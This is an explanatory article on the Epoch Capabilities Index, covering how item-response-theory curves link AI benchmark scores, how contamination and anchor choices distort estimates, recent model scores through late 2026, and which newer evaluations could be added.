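*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The formula is the two-parameter curve from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores, without using release dates, developers or computing power.

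A benchmark's slope depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

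ARC-AGI separates similar models better than WeirdML does, but a model needs to improve much less to go from failing most of it to passing most of it. Leading models have recently gained 14 points a year on the index. At that rate, the change takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

The formula doesn't define the scale's zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other score is relative to those two models.

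### How contamination spreads

A small example with *α* = 1 shows how a link works and how it can go wrong. An old benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model X takes both the old benchmark and a new one, while the stronger model Y takes only the new one. In the last column, X was trained on some of the old benchmark's answers.

| | No contamination | X's old score contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| X's score on the old benchmark | 88% | 95% |
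| X's capability | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| X's score on the new benchmark | 27% | 27% |
| Difficulty of the new benchmark | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Y's score on the new benchmark | 95% | 95% |
| Y's capability | 5.9 | 6.9 |

Y never took the contaminated test, but its estimated capability still rises by almost 1. X now looks stronger than it is, so its 27% makes the new benchmark look harder and Y's 95% more impressive. Models that took only the old benchmark keep their scores, so progress from them to Y looks faster than it was.

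Contamination on the new benchmark has the opposite effect. If X's old score is clean but leaked answers lift its new score from 27% to 50%, the new benchmark looks easier and Y's estimated capability falls to 4.9.

A leak inflates the linking model's estimated capability most when the model already scores near the top of the old test. Going from 88% to 95% adds 0.95 to the estimate, while going from 50% to 57% adds only 0.28. Questions from old benchmarks have also had the most time to leak.

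Using more linking models reduces the error if only some of them had the answers in their training data. With five linking models that count equally, X's contamination would raise the new benchmark's estimated difficulty by about 0.2 instead of 0.95. If all five had similar training data and gained as much as X, averaging wouldn't reduce the error. Errors can also add up along a chain of benchmarks. If each of five links added an upward error of 0.2, the newest models would be placed one unit too high.

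*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives a real example of this. Zhu estimated model quality from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast AI prices were falling for a given quality. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models, which agreed with the original at 0.998. But it changed the distances between them enough to move the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total decline of 0.73.

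Ho and colleagues also tested whether models appear more capable on benchmarks that developers publicize. They estimated each model's capability from benchmarks on which leading developers had publicized their scores, then from benchmarks on which no developer had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher for the first group, which is less than three months of progress at the rate they measured. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only about ten benchmarks in each group, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. It is also weak evidence about any single model.

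### Testing the method

The Rosetta Stone paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fitted curves' R², the share of the variation in scores that they explain, averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

Ho and colleagues also checked the index against METR's time horizon. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of METR's models, then predicted the horizons of the rest with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, higher than the index, but with only about ten models. These figures somewhat overstate how well every predictor works, because almost any two measures that rise over time will rank models released years apart in the same order.

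The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. To test forecasting, the researchers extended the trend as of September 2024, which slightly underestimated the next year's models. Extending the full trend to October 2028 gave a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The paper's forecast already looks too low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 ECI points and the trend is about 13 points a year. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, the trend reaches about 166 in November 2026. Even the fastest rate in the interval reaches only about 170, which is below the best model's score of 174.

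Epoch AI also hopes the method can give early warning if AI starts to speed up its own development. In simulations where every model's progress suddenly doubled, Ho and colleagues detected the change within two to three months at moderate noise levels. But when nothing had changed, the method raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. If progress doubled in one period out of ten and the method always caught it, fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

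On the real data, the method estimated that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2 that the paper had set.

### Readings in late 2026

The later index shows a clearer break. Epoch AI found that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year.

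| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The last two scores come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and the others come from September 1 data. Epoch AI changed its calculation between the two, but this moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

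Extrapolating the trend up to September gives a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the very top of that range. This could mean that progress is starting to speed up or that Fable 5.2 is an unusually good model, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is one data point.

Scores can also change after a model's release because each new result changes the whole fit. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 by late October, and Astra was at 169 by November. A two-point revision equals almost two months of progress, so comparisons between two models should use scores from the same day.

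### Is a point the same size everywhere?

Epoch AI says that only the differences between ECI scores are meaningful. In theory, going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The 24-point difference between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 would then be 1.2 times as large as the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

This depends on the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines that stop at 0% and 100%, and these did about as well in cross-validation, which tests predictions on scores left out of the fit. But the two shapes can give different distances for the same scores. With *α* = 1, a rise from 88% to 95% is 0.95 units on the S-curve, but 0.28 on a straight line as steep as the middle of that curve. Using many benchmarks reduces the problem, since a model near the top of one test is usually in the middle of another. Some of the problem remains, because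 we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

The order of the models is therefore more reliable than the distances between them, and a claim that progress has sped up depends on the distances.

Time horizons can give the points a more concrete meaning. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, close to the 131 days that METR measured for models since 2023.

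This agreement supports the trend, but it doesn't show that the conversion is reliable for the newest models. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about three and a half hours, so the same rule gives Fable 5.2 a horizon of about 100 hours. That is far above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements, and Fithian's results suggest that time horizons don't have equal steps either.

The index also has no human test-takers. A reader can't tell from it whether a score of 174 is above or below a professional's, or whether a model with that score can do a particular job. The two models at the top of the index were among those that fell short in Hong's tests of real work.

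### One number for uneven abilities

A single capability score makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and they mostly are. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields.

Part of this correlation comes from comparing models of very different ages, since a 2026 model beats a 2023 model at almost everything. The correlation is probably weaker among models released in the same month, which matters to someone choosing between them.

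Leading models have different strengths. In Lee's figures, Astra scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress. Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead in software engineering. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

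A highly specialized model may get a low general score despite being excellent in its own field. Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These show where a model is unusually strong or weak, but they use fewer benchmarks and are noisier than the general score.

### What the intervals leave out

In November 2026 Epoch AI began using a Bayesian calculation, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best fit. Barry (2026) argues in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets readers compare models directly. For example, Astra had a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

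Those probabilities are reliable only if the formula is right and the scores fairly reflect each model's ability. They don't account for the possibility that a developer trained on the tests, or that one model had a better harness.

The choice of anchors also affects the width of the intervals. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty because they are fixed, and those of models near them have little. In the September data, the 90% interval was about 2 points wide for GPT-5.1, 6 points for Claude Fable 5 and 39 points for StableLM, a weak model from 2023 with a score of 54. The index is least precise for models furthest from its anchors, and each new record moves the frontier further from them.

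The calculation can't use a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI changes it to 99.9%. With *α* = 1, a score of 99.9% puts a model 6.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it 4.6 units above. A model's other scores keep its estimated capability from moving that far, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, found that the choice of replacement value still affects the index.

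Faulty questions cause the opposite error, because they cap even a perfect model's score. If the cap is 84%, the formula with *α* = 1 would place that model only 1.7 units above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it was. Such faults are common. In the round of benchmark reviews that Mantell and Stewart describe, Epoch AI rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and did not have enough information to judge four others.

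### Few models take the same tests

The Rosetta Stone data contain 1,324 scores, or 19% of the 6,802 there would be if every model had been run on every benchmark. That is about seven benchmarks per model. The gaps aren't random, because few people run a 2023 model on a test it would certainly fail, or a 2026 model on a test that earlier models already passed. The oldest and newest models are therefore connected mostly through the models in between.

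FrontierCode shows how much the choice of linking model can matter. Cognition ran eight models on both versions. If it had run only one, and the versions were linked with *α* = 1 for both, the new version would be 0.4 units harder based on Claude Opus 5.5, which fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, but 1.3 units harder based on Kimi K3, which fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The results from all eight models clearly show that the new version also has a steeper slope.

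Epoch AI reduces this risk by including a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Ho and colleagues found similar results when they varied the required overlap, although a looser requirement produced more outliers. Epoch AI also runs some benchmarks itself with a consistent setup, which helps because developers may report only their best results. But many outside scores come from different harnesses. When a model had several results on one benchmark, Ho and colleagues used the highest, which slightly favors models tested more often.

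The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI looks for tests that are diverse, widely used, economically valuable and not yet saturated. Progress in the models therefore affects which tests are used to measure them, because a new benchmark usually appears after the best models have passed an old one. When nearly all models fail a new benchmark, their scores provide little evidence of how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones. The estimates change as results from later models provide better evidence.

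To see how much the choice of benchmarks mattered, the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as before, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on one or two tests. But every selection came from the same pool, which the researchers say probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. If AI is improving faster at work that is easy to score than at other work, all of the selections will overstate progress on that other work.

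There is also no neutral way to count benchmarks. If someone splits one test into two similar halves, the index gives the same questions twice the weight. Using results for individual questions would solve this, but only total scores are available for many benchmarks.

### Which of the newer tests could join the index

The index can only use scores between 0 and 1 from tests that several models have taken under similar conditions. Epoch AI therefore leaves out tests with Elo ratings, which are not limited to that range. The newer kinds of evaluation meet these requirements to very different degrees.

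| Evaluation | Could it join? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Benchmarking, ATLAS | Yes, after conversion | The ability estimate predicts a score on the full item bank |
| Automated Capability Discovery | Only with a saved set of tasks | A new search gives each model different tasks |
| Bloom | No | An elicitation rate describes behavior, not capability |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Each harness needs its own entry |
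| METR's tasks | Yes, as a success rate | A time horizon has no maximum |
| Remote Labor Index | Yes | Graders must keep the same standard |
| GDPval-AA | No | It reports Elo ratings |
| Vending-Bench | Not as it stands | Profit has no agreed maximum |
| EvoPathBench | No | It measures change from saved experience, not a model's overall level |
| CRUX | No | Too few models and tasks |
| ForecastBench | One round at a time | Later models may know the answers to earlier rounds |
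| FutureEval | Not as a head-to-head score | The score depends on the human team |

ARC-AGI-3 needs separate entries in the index for its two harnesses. With *α* = 1, GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on them put the same model 0.5 and 6.9 units above the test's difficulty. Mixing results from the two would make much of the difference between the harnesses look like a difference between models.

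Vending-Bench could join the index if evaluators divided each balance by the most an agent could earn. If that maximum were $63,000, a rough estimate for a good strategy, Astra's average of $15,515 would score 25%. If a better strategy could earn $100,000, the same average would score 16%. The competitive version still couldn't join, because an agent's balance there depends on its rivals.

ForecastBench could add each round as a separate benchmark, linked through models that answered more than one round. This is close to how it already adjusts for difficulty. The rounds linked by each model would have to be close together in time, because older models get worse at forecasting as their knowledge goes out of date.

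CRUX fits the index least well. A paper's score of 2 out of 6 could become a fraction, but with one or two agents per question, there is almost no overlap for estimating difficulty. The CRUX team also learned most of what it did from reading logs, and a capability score can't include those findings.
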